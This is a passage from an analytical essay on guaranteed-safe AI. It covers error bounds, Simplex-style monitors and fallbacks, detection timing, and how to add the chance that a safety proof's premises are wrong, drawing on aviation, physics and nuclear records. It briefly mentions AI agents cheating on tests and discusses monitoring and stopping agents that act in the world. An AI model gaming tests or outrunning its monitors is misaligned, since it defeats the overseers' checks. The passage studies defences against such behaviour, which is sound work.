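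The reply is strongest where physics sets the limits of the set. Drivers can't brake harder than their tyres allow, however they respond to automated cars. A limit based on how hard people usually brake is much less secure, because they can exceed it if they have a reason to. The IEEE definition of "reasonably foreseeable" depends partly on how often a behaviour occurs, so a developer who follows it may set the less secure kind of limit.

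Wider sets reduce performance. The table uses the earlier example at 30 metres a second and assumes that cars are 5 metres long and drive at exactly the safe gap. The last column shows what happens if the leader brakes at 10 m/s² and the follower does only what the rule requires.

| Assumed limit on the leader's braking | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 64 m | 1,560 | 56 km/h |
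| 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,230 | 34 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 94 m | 1,090 | No collision |
| No limit | 139 m | 750 | No collision |

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that a car guaranteed never to hit the one ahead, anywhere, would have to assume that the car ahead has the best brakes in the world. It would be safe but "not very useful", and it would slow the traffic around it. Allowing for pedestrians who might be hidden restricts the car even more. According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near anything that could conceal a person, even when nobody is there.

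Koopman and colleagues suggest reducing excess caution by dividing the operating conditions into many small domains, each with its own limits and proof. A car on a dry, flat road then doesn't have to keep the gap that an icy hill would require. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its domain.

Developers can treat AI agents the same way, by assuming that any of them might cheat and designing the checks so that cheating fails. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. This requires no estimate of how fast cheating spreads, but somebody has to write hidden tests good enough to catch it.

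The approach is hardest to apply when an AI system's main effect is on what people believe. A grid operator who reads a message from the system could respond by opening any circuit breaker within reach. If the set includes all those responses and some of them cause a blackout, no message can pass. Interlocks that physically prevent dangerous switching would shrink the set. The developer could also assume that operators ignore bad advice, but that assumption is least reliable for the most persuasive AI systems.

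## Monitoring the bound in operation and falling back when it fails

A designer who can't establish an error bound beforehand can check it while the system runs, and switch to a more cautious controller when the check fails. The positioning device's fast controller, with a bandwidth of 8, is proven stable for delays of up to 0.1 seconds. Covering delays of up to 0.25 seconds would mean running at less than half that bandwidth all the time. The engineer could instead keep the fast controller, time the motor's response to each command, and switch to a bandwidth of 3 as soon as a response takes longer than 0.1 seconds. The device would then run slowly only when the delay requires it. The slow controller passes the stability test for any delay below 0.33 seconds.

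The slow controller also has an error bound. If the delay rises to 0.6 seconds, the device is unstable under either controller. Monitoring lets the designer rely on a loose bound, which is usually easier to defend than a tight one.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. It combines an advanced controller that has not been proved safe, a simple backup that has, and a monitor that switches between them. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a thesis that Sha supervised, says the resulting system keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated flight controller for normal use and a secondary one as a backup.

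The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second towards a wall 140 metres away and can brake at 8 m/s². A monitor that only checks for collisions within the next three seconds would let the car continue. After three seconds the car would be 50 metres from the wall and would need 56 to stop. The monitor therefore needs the set of states from which the backup can recover, which is computed from a model. If ice halves the braking, the car needs 112 metres to stop, and a monitor that still uses 56 will switch too late.

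*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this by adding a monitor for the uncertainty itself. The monitor can trigger a switch to the backup controller even if the state is still inside the region where the original rule would leave the advanced controller in charge. The backup is also designed to tolerate some physical faults. In the car, wheels that slip more than expected could trigger braking while the wall was still far away.

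### Proving one escape plan at a time

A classic Simplex backup needs a proof that covers every state in which it might take over, and for many nonlinear systems nobody knows how to produce one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans during operation. At each step:

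1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup planner adds a series of further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. For an uncertain system, it calculates every state the plan could lead to.
4. If the plan passes, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

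Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The proof shows by induction that the system always holds a plan that is safe from its current state. A plan must also end in a state where the system can remain indefinitely, such as a car stopped at the roadside or aircraft flying in separate circles. The monitor would have saved the car heading for the wall by rejecting its plan, which required 146 metres for three more seconds of driving and then stopping.

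They tested the method on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, built for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no black-box monitor, two passed within 175 feet of each other. The usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet. With the monitor enforcing a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming no closer than 1,500.5 feet, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

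In these tests, the monitor's model was the same simulation that represented the real aircraft, so its predictions had no error. With fifteen aircraft, a prediction error of slightly more than half a foot could have led to a violation of the 1,500-foot limit, although a collision would have required a far larger error. Simulation speed is another obstacle. A laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so checking a 30-second plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about eight seconds, but the controllers chose a new strategy every two seconds.

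Checking short plans keeps prediction errors small. Without steering feedback, the warehouse vehicle's possible position error is 1.6 centimetres after ten steps but passes half a metre after 42. If accurate sensors measure the vehicle's position every ten steps, the verifier can restart its prediction each time with almost no position error.

Short proofs don't make the model right more often. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a model error, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand consecutive ten-step proofs all apply, the same as for a single 10,000-step proof. Using short proofs is safer only when the monitor detects an error and the escape plan still works.

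### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The designer still has to decide what the monitor should measure. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the conditions automatically from a verified model, together with a proof that any run meeting them inherits the model's safety guarantee. Their example is a water tank whose controller adjusts the flow at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and contains x, the model allows a flow f of at most

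f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

A tank that holds 10 litres and contains 9.5, with a controller that acts every second, can take in up to 0.5 litres a second.

A monitor that only checked whether the level was below 10 litres would raise the alarm after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex produces three better checks. A controller monitor rejects any command above 0.5 before the valve moves and substitutes a command already proved safe. A model monitor compares each new level with the model's prediction, so it detects a faulty valve, but possibly too late. If the valve lets in 0.7 litres a second when set to 0.5, the tank reaches 10.2 litres before the next reading. A prediction monitor tests each command before it runs against the largest deviation the designer considers possible. If the valve may let in 0.1 litres a second too much, the monitor permits a setting of at most 0.4.

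The prediction monitor needs its own error bound. If the valve actually lets in 0.2 litres a second too much, a setting of 0.4 raises the level to 10.1, and the tank overflows even though the monitor approved the command. Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can be infinitely far from the model. Without a bound, their monitors still detect departures from the model at each reading, but the fallback is only a best effort.

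An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger either. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball that is proved never to rise above its starting height. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses some, so it violates the verified monitors even though it stays well below the height limit. The designer can avoid such alarms by proving the result for a looser model that lets the ball lose some speed.

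ModelPlex can also supervise a learned controller, because it checks the controller's outputs regardless of how the controller computes them. This can save a great deal of modeling work. Platzer estimates that a model listing all the decisions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, would have had about half a trillion cases.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best operating record for a monitor and backup of this kind comes from fighter aircraft. Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force pilots flew 34 F-16s into the ground, killing 24 people, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). As Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft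 is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, unless the pilot overrides it.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. Both organizations helped develop the system, and their counts omit crashes it failed to prevent and occasions when it took over unnecessarily, though the pilots they count would probably have died without it. Israel will soon fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

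Auto GCAS doesn't have to identify why a pilot isn't pulling up, because the same manoeuvre works whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. It therefore covers causes its designers never listed, as long as the aircraft is undamaged and heading for ground that is on the map. The designers' problem was also unusually favourable, because terrain hardly changes, engineers can measure how an F-16 climbs, and a single manoeuvre ends the danger within seconds. A new tower missing from the map, or damage that weakened the climb, would violate the system's assumptions.

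### Detecting, switching and recovering in time

For any monitor and backup to prevent harm,

detection time + switching time + recovery time < time from the start of the fault to irreversible harm.

Suppose a monitor takes one reading a second and waits for five abnormal readings in a row before it raises an alarm. Switching to the backup takes one second and recovery takes ten, so the whole response takes 16 seconds. The backup can then prevent a harm that would occur 20 seconds after the fault begins, but not one that would occur after 12 seconds, even if every component works as designed.

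Waiting for fewer readings shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Suppose each reading independently has a 1% chance of being abnormal when nothing is wrong.

| Abnormal readings needed in a row | Average time between false alarms | Total response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 12 days | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 3 years | 15 seconds |
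| 5 | 320 years | 16 seconds |

With these figures, waiting four extra seconds reduces false alarms from hundreds a day to almost none. But this assumes the readings are independent, which is unlikely. Suppose 1% are still abnormal, but each abnormal reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, as might happen when a gust shakes a sensor. Five in a row would then occur about every 53 minutes instead of every 320 years. Operators who get a false alarm every hour are likely to ignore the monitor or turn it off. Real faults can be intermittent too. If a fault shows up in only 90% of readings, it takes about seven seconds on average to get five abnormal readings in a row.

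An F-16 can't wait that long. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, describes an incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a jet that would have fallen from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet. Falling at an average of more than 1,100 feet a second, the jet would have lost over 5,600 more feet if the recovery had begun five seconds later. The positioning device would need a faster monitor too. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, an error of one millimetre grows to a metre in about ten seconds, so a 16-second response would come too late. Taking twenty readings a second would reduce the detection time to a quarter of a second, if the sensors were good enough.

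No choice of threshold helps if the fault doesn't affect anything the monitor measures, as with effects that the model has no variable for.

### When the bound fails and there is no time to switch

Exceeding an error bound doesn't always lead straight to disaster. Wei, Kang and colleagues, in *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control*, prove that a suitably designed controller can keep a system in a set somewhat larger than the safe one. Their controller uses a safety index φ, which is zero or less when the system is safe. Whenever φ is positive, the controller pushes it down at a rate of at least γ(φ), for every model in the uncertainty set. Suppose an effect outside that set moves the system at a speed of at most M, and φ changes by at most k for each unit of movement. Then φ never exceeds the value at which

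γ(φ) = kM.

Suppose a robot must stay behind a line, and its controller pushes it back at 2 centimetres a second for each centimetre it is past the line. If an unmodelled drift pushes it forward at up to 10 centimetres a second, it goes at most 5 centimetres past the line. With twice the drift, it could go 10 centimetres past. If the nearest obstacle is 8 centimetres beyond the line, the robot is safe in the first case but could hit the obstacle in the second.

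The designer still needs a known limit on M to determine how far the robot can go, and not every error has a useful one. In the positioning device, the error caused by a long delay grows with the swings, so M keeps rising until the motor reaches its limits. The controller also needs enough power to counteract the error. Wei and colleagues simulated a robot arm with an uncertain payload and found that their original safety index and a hand-tuned one both left many states from which no permitted command was safe for every model in the set. An automatically optimized index left no such states among the 250,000 they sampled.

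### Guarantees that permit some violations

The online method of Ho and colleagues, which narrows down the model while the controller runs, limits the number of violations instead of ruling them out. At each step, the controller chooses a model that fits all the data so far and acts as if that model were nearly right. The total number of violations is at most

N × (2cD/ρ + 1).

D is the width of the original set, ρ is the error in the model that the controller can tolerate, and c measures how much more the learner changes its model than the data require. N is the largest number of violations the controller would make if its model were always within ρ of the truth. If N is 3, c is 2 and D is ten times ρ, the limit is 123 violations, and doubling D raises it to 243.

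In 900 simulated tests, the method swung a pole upright on a moving cart only slightly less well than a controller that knew the true system. The cart can try again after the pole falls because the fall does no lasting damage. But the guarantee limits only the number of violations to 123, not how bad each one is, so a chemical plant could explode at its first violation, with no chance to try again, and still be within the limit. The learner can also use the data from a mistake only if the system survives it.

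A designer could count a violation whenever the system crosses a warning line well short of danger. Violations would then be tolerable if the system could go only a limited distance past the line. Ho and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the system's state, but it grows exponentially with D. In a case where the exponential factor was 148, doubling the width of the uncertainty set would raise it to about 22,000. A guarantee that loose would not show that a plant stays below its pressure limit.

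### What could take over from an AI system?

When an AI agent works only on files inside an isolated computer, stopping it and restoring a saved copy of the files is a good fallback. If the agent can access the outside world, stopping it may be too late. If a monitor needs five seconds to detect a problem and one more to cut off access, an agent that makes 50 requests a second makes 300 requests before it is cut off. Restoring the files doesn't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again.

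The operator can hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue for, say, ten minutes, so that a person or program can cancel them. This works if the monitor usually detects problems within that time. The delay would be acceptable for invoices but perhaps not for customer support. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example when it is halfway through moving a database. Following Mehmood and colleagues, the operator could require a tested way to undo or finish each change before the agent begins it.

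A power grid can't just shut down when the monitor finds a problem, because a blackout is the harm the operator wants to prevent. The natural backup is the conventional control system, but its decades of experience come from grids run in the conventional way. Suppose the largest power station supplies 500 megawatts, and an AI system saves money by keeping only 200 megawatts in reserve. If the station fails just after the conventional system takes over, the grid is 300 megawatts short and the operator has to cut off customers. The monitor must therefore reject any schedule from which the backup couldn't recover, which removes some of the savings that justified using AI. The backup would also fail if it relied on the same mistaken demand forecast as the AI system.

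For open-ended work, such as running a research programme or advising a government, it is hard to say what the backup would be. Nobody has a model precise enough to separate an abnormal result from an original one, so the monitor has little to compare the system's behaviour with. Detection may take months, and by then other people have built on a false result or acted on bad advice. People could take over, but only if the organization kept enough staff who still knew how to do the work. An organization that can't meet these conditions could restrict the AI system to proposals that people check one at a time before acting on them. The work could then go no faster than people could check it.

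## Adding the chance that the bound is wrong to the guaranteed risk

Even with a monitor and a backup, a guarantee can rest on a false error bound, and someone deciding whether to rely on it needs a figure for the whole risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to calculate one. They studied scientific reports that put the chance of a catastrophe very low, and pointed out that such a figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. For a guarantee that depends on an error bound, their formula becomes

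overall risk = P(harm if the bound holds) × P(the bound holds) + P(harm if the bound fails) × P(the bound fails).

Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system running a power grid has at most a one in a million chance of causing a major blackout in a year. An engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model's error bounds are too small, and a 10% chance of a blackout if they are. The overall risk is then

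0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the proved figure.

| Change to the example | Overall risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1,001 |
| A proof a thousand times stronger | 1,000 |
| A 0.1% chance that the bounds are too small | 101 |
| A 1% chance of a blackout if they are | 101 |
| Both of the last two changes | 11 |

A weaker proved limit of 1 in 10,000 would raise the overall risk to only 1.1 in 1,000. The developer would do better to spend the effort on the error bounds, or on a backup that makes a blackout less likely when the bounds fail.

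The chance of harm after a bound fails can be well below 100%. For example, the positioning device still settles with a delay of 0.15 seconds, although its guarantee only covers delays up to 0.1 seconds. But an AI planner that searches for plans its model overrates will tend to find the cases where a failed bound leads to harm.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is already tiny, doubt about the calculation is more likely to raise the estimated risk than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case in which a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With a figure that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

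### Errors that a proof checker can't find

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The chance that the argument is sound is

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct).

A formal proof with a small, trusted checker brings the last factor close to 1 but does not change the others. When American scientists tested the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb in 1954, they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

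Physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their safety argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

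The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this reasoning. Anyone asking whether collisions destroy planets must live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They corrected the argument and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger. A proof checker would have accepted the original argument, because the mistake was in how the scientists interpreted their evidence, not in their arithmetic.

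Ord and colleagues cite a rough estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They treat this as a lower limit on how many papers have serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. The estimate is a loose guide to AI world models, which may get more scrutiny than an average paper but also make many more claims.

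### How often stated errors have been too small

The record in physics is more direct, because scientists publish an error estimate with each measurement and others later measure the same quantity more accurately. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how often the later values fell outside the ranges given with earlier measurements. For a 98% range, this should happen about 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it happened 7% of the time. In seven other groups of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

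Measured values of the speed of light shifted by much more than their error bars. A dip in the values from the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed itself was changing, as the blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) recounts.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a far larger comparison, using about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the pair's combined stated uncertainty. The table shows how often this ratio exceeded 2 and how often it exceeded 5.

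| Field | Measurements | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 35% | 12% |
| Expected with normally distributed errors | | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Large disagreements were therefore tens of thousands of times more common than the normal distribution predicts. A disagreement doesn't show which measurement is wrong, and some of the medical disagreements reflect real differences between groups of patients. But two measurements with the same mistake agree, so errors could be more common than the table suggests.

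Old or careless work doesn't explain the pattern. Most of the laboratory comparisons were less than 16 years old, and dropping results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. Six leading national laboratories did much better than average on physical standards such as length and mass, but they had about as many extreme disagreements as other laboratories on measurements such as mercury in salmon. A good record in one subject is evidently weak evidence about another, so a developer's sound models of machines give little reason to trust its models of people.

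Forecasts can be worse than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, discuss nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990. The best-fitting distribution of the errors puts almost half of outcomes more than two standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 5% for a normal distribution. The forecasters didn't say how probable their ranges were, so the comparison depends on assuming that each range was meant to cover 68% of outcomes. Weather forecasters do much better because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, neither of which is true of someone setting error bounds for a new kind of AI system.

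### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft, medical devices or nuclear power plants should meet standards at least as strict as theirs. Nuclear power is a useful test of such standards because engineers calculated the risk of an accident early on, and reactors have since run for decades.

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team traced how equipment faults and human errors could combine, and calculated the probability of each combination. In 1978 a review group appointed by the commission couldn't say whether the figure was too high or too low, but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty. The next year, part of a reactor core melted at Three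 Mile Island.

The world's power reactors have now operated for a total of about 20,000 years, so the study's figure would predict about one core melt. The actual number depends on how one counts.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if 1 in 20,000 were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
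| Reactors that melted, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus smaller fuel melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France (two) | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.001% |
| US water-cooled power reactors only, over roughly 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The last column treats every event as independent, which is wrong for Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled three reactors. Counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the prediction, but counting them as one event hides that a single cause can destroy several cores, which a calculation for one reactor at a time would leave out.

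Defenders of the calculation can reasonably leave out Chernobyl, because Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors and the Soviet design was very different. The smaller melts also happened in other kinds of reactor. But an analyst who decides what to exclude after seeing the accidents can make almost any prediction look good. Operators have improved their plants after each accident, so the average over all years may overstate today's risk.

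Every count gives a rate between three and eight times the predicted one, but the American record alone is too short to show that the prediction was wrong. This is a fairly good result for a 1975 calculation about complicated machines. NASA's prediction for the space shuttle was far less accurate. Fast Company (2024) reports that NASA officially predicted one failure in 100,000 launches. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights.

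The nuclear record supports figures of around 1 in 10,000 a year but gives much less support to a claim of one in a million, which would take about 3 million accident-free years to confirm by testing alone. Premises can also fail, as at Fukushima, where the operator had assessed the plant against a tsunami about 6 metres high and the one that arrived reached about 14.

### Estimating the chance of a wrong premise

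Any estimate of the chance that a bound is wrong rests on an argument that may also be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, because that would take a further argument, which could be flawed too. An auditor can still make a usable estimate. If the auditor finds 0.1% and 10% equally plausible as the chance of a wrong bound, the estimate is their average, 5.05%. Different weights would change the average, but it would stay between 0.1% and 10%.

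Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. In one of their examples, a report gives a risk of one in a billion, and allowing for the chance that its argument is flawed raises this to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and the report's figure should be used unchanged, the weighted average of the two figures is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

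This limits the effect of further doubt, but the auditor still needs a source for the first numbers, and a track record can help. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* suggests that after N cases with K big surprises, counting the first case as a surprise, the chance that the next case brings another is about K/N. If a team has built 50 world models and the bounds of two later proved wrong, K is 3 and the estimate is 6%. This rule assumes that surprises are unrelated and that the next model resembles the earlier ones. It also needs cases that would have exposed a bad bound. If a grid model has been used only in mild weather, the fact that its bound held is weak evidence that the bound is right. For the first model of its kind, N and K are both 1, so the rule gives 100%, which reflects the lack of a record more than knowledge of the risk.

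The auditor may then have only expert judgement, which has the same weaknesses as a bound chosen without measurements. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that we have to use such rough probabilities when we can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. Using a rough figure of 1% is more honest than leaving the term out, which amounts to setting it at zero. But the auditor should report the figure as a judgement, with a range, so that readers don't assume it is as precise as the proof.

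A regulator who doesn't trust any estimate can work backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose the limit is one blackout in 100,000 years and a failed bound would lead to a blackout 10% of the time. The chance of a wrong bound then has to be below 1 in 10,000, even if the proved risk is zero. To show this using the rule for failure-free trials, the developer would need about 30,000 comparable bounds that had all held.

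Ord and colleagues included the chance of a flawed safety argument when they considered the risk from the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

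Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove they are harmless. With no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Running a grid with AI is different because it could cause a blackout in known ways. The conventional control system could cause one too, so the regulator should apply the same formula to its risk.

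### What a second model or a wider margin adds

A second argument reduces the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The main safety report on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments, each covering the case where the earlier ones fail. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that lasted would probably keep an electric charge, and that even lasting, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

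An AI developer could similarly require a schedule to pass with two world models. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If a blackout has a 10% chance of happening when both are wrong, the second term of the formula falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

Independence is hard to achieve. If a tenth of each model's 1% chance of being wrong comes from a mistake that both share, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.11%, eleven times the chance if their errors were independent. Adding a third model subject to the same mistake would lower the chance that all are wrong only to 0.10%. Bailey argues that checks on a measurement are never completely independent, because they always share some people, methods, equipment, theory or biases.

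Agreement between results can even be a sign of bias. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a set of experiments that compared two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. The experimenters knew that the ratio should be 1, and their results clustered so tightly around 1 that the odds against this happening by chance were 200 to 1. Two modelling teams could be under similar pressure if they know which schedule the customer hopes to approve, so they should finish their models before seeing it.

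Comparing independent methods helps in estimating errors. According to *Hubble tensions* (2022), astronomers measuring how fast the universe expands badly underestimated their errors until about 2000, partly because they usually estimated them without such comparisons. Around then they began measuring distances in several separate ways and explicitly allowing for the remaining errors.

Safety margins help less than they would if errors were normally distributed. In Bailey's nuclear physics data, 3.3% of pairs of measurements differed by more than 5 times the stated uncertainty, and 0.9% by more than 10 times. Doubling the margin therefore cut failures by a factor of less than four, compared with almost 40 quadrillion for normal errors. If the same pattern continued, a one in a million failure rate would require a margin of nearly 1,000 times the stated uncertainty, which would make most guarantees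 vacuous.

A margin does cover some causes nobody has thought of, provided their effects are small. At the LEP collider in Geneva, physicists took years to discover that current leaking from electric trains was disturbing the magnets and affecting their measurements of a particle's mass. A wide enough error bar would have covered the trains' effect without anyone knowing about it.

### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

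Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can accept all this and still reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and that theirs are at least explicit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that it isn't clear that this approach needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than its rivals.

The first part of the reply is correct, and the formula also applies to rival methods. Suppose a developer has tested an agent on a million tasks without a disaster. If the tests resemble real use, the disaster rate is at most about 3 per million. If there is a 5% chance that the tests don't resemble real use, and the rate would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 53 per million. Most of that risk comes from the chance that an assumption is false, as it did with the proof. A critic who rejects proofs because their premises might be false would therefore have to reject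 the tests too.

Writing a premise down also makes it easier to check. If a world model includes the premise that demand never rises by more than 5% in ten minutes, a sceptic can search the records for counterexamples, and a monitor can raise an alarm when one occurs. These checks may lower both the chance that the premise is false and the harm if it is, though by how much depends on the system. The premise that tests resemble real use is much harder to check. But nobody could have written down the collider argument's premise about surviving planets, because nobody had noticed it.

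The supporters also point out that developers can reuse a world model for many AI systems, which spreads the cost, but reuse also spreads any mistake in the model. If 100 systems each had their own model with a 1% chance of being wrong, one model would be wrong on average. If they all shared one such model, there would be a 1% chance that all 100 lost their guarantees at once and a 99% chance that none did. The expected number of lost guarantees is the same, but a country might recover from one failed grid controller and not from 100 failing at once.

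The reply therefore works as a defence against rival methods, but it doesn't supply the chance that the bound is wrong, which has to go into the formula. A regulator comparing two systems might reasonably prefer the one with written premises without knowing exactly how likely they are to be false. To approve either system, though, the regulator still has to decide whether 1% is too low a guess for that chance, and a proof of one in a million doesn't help with that decision.
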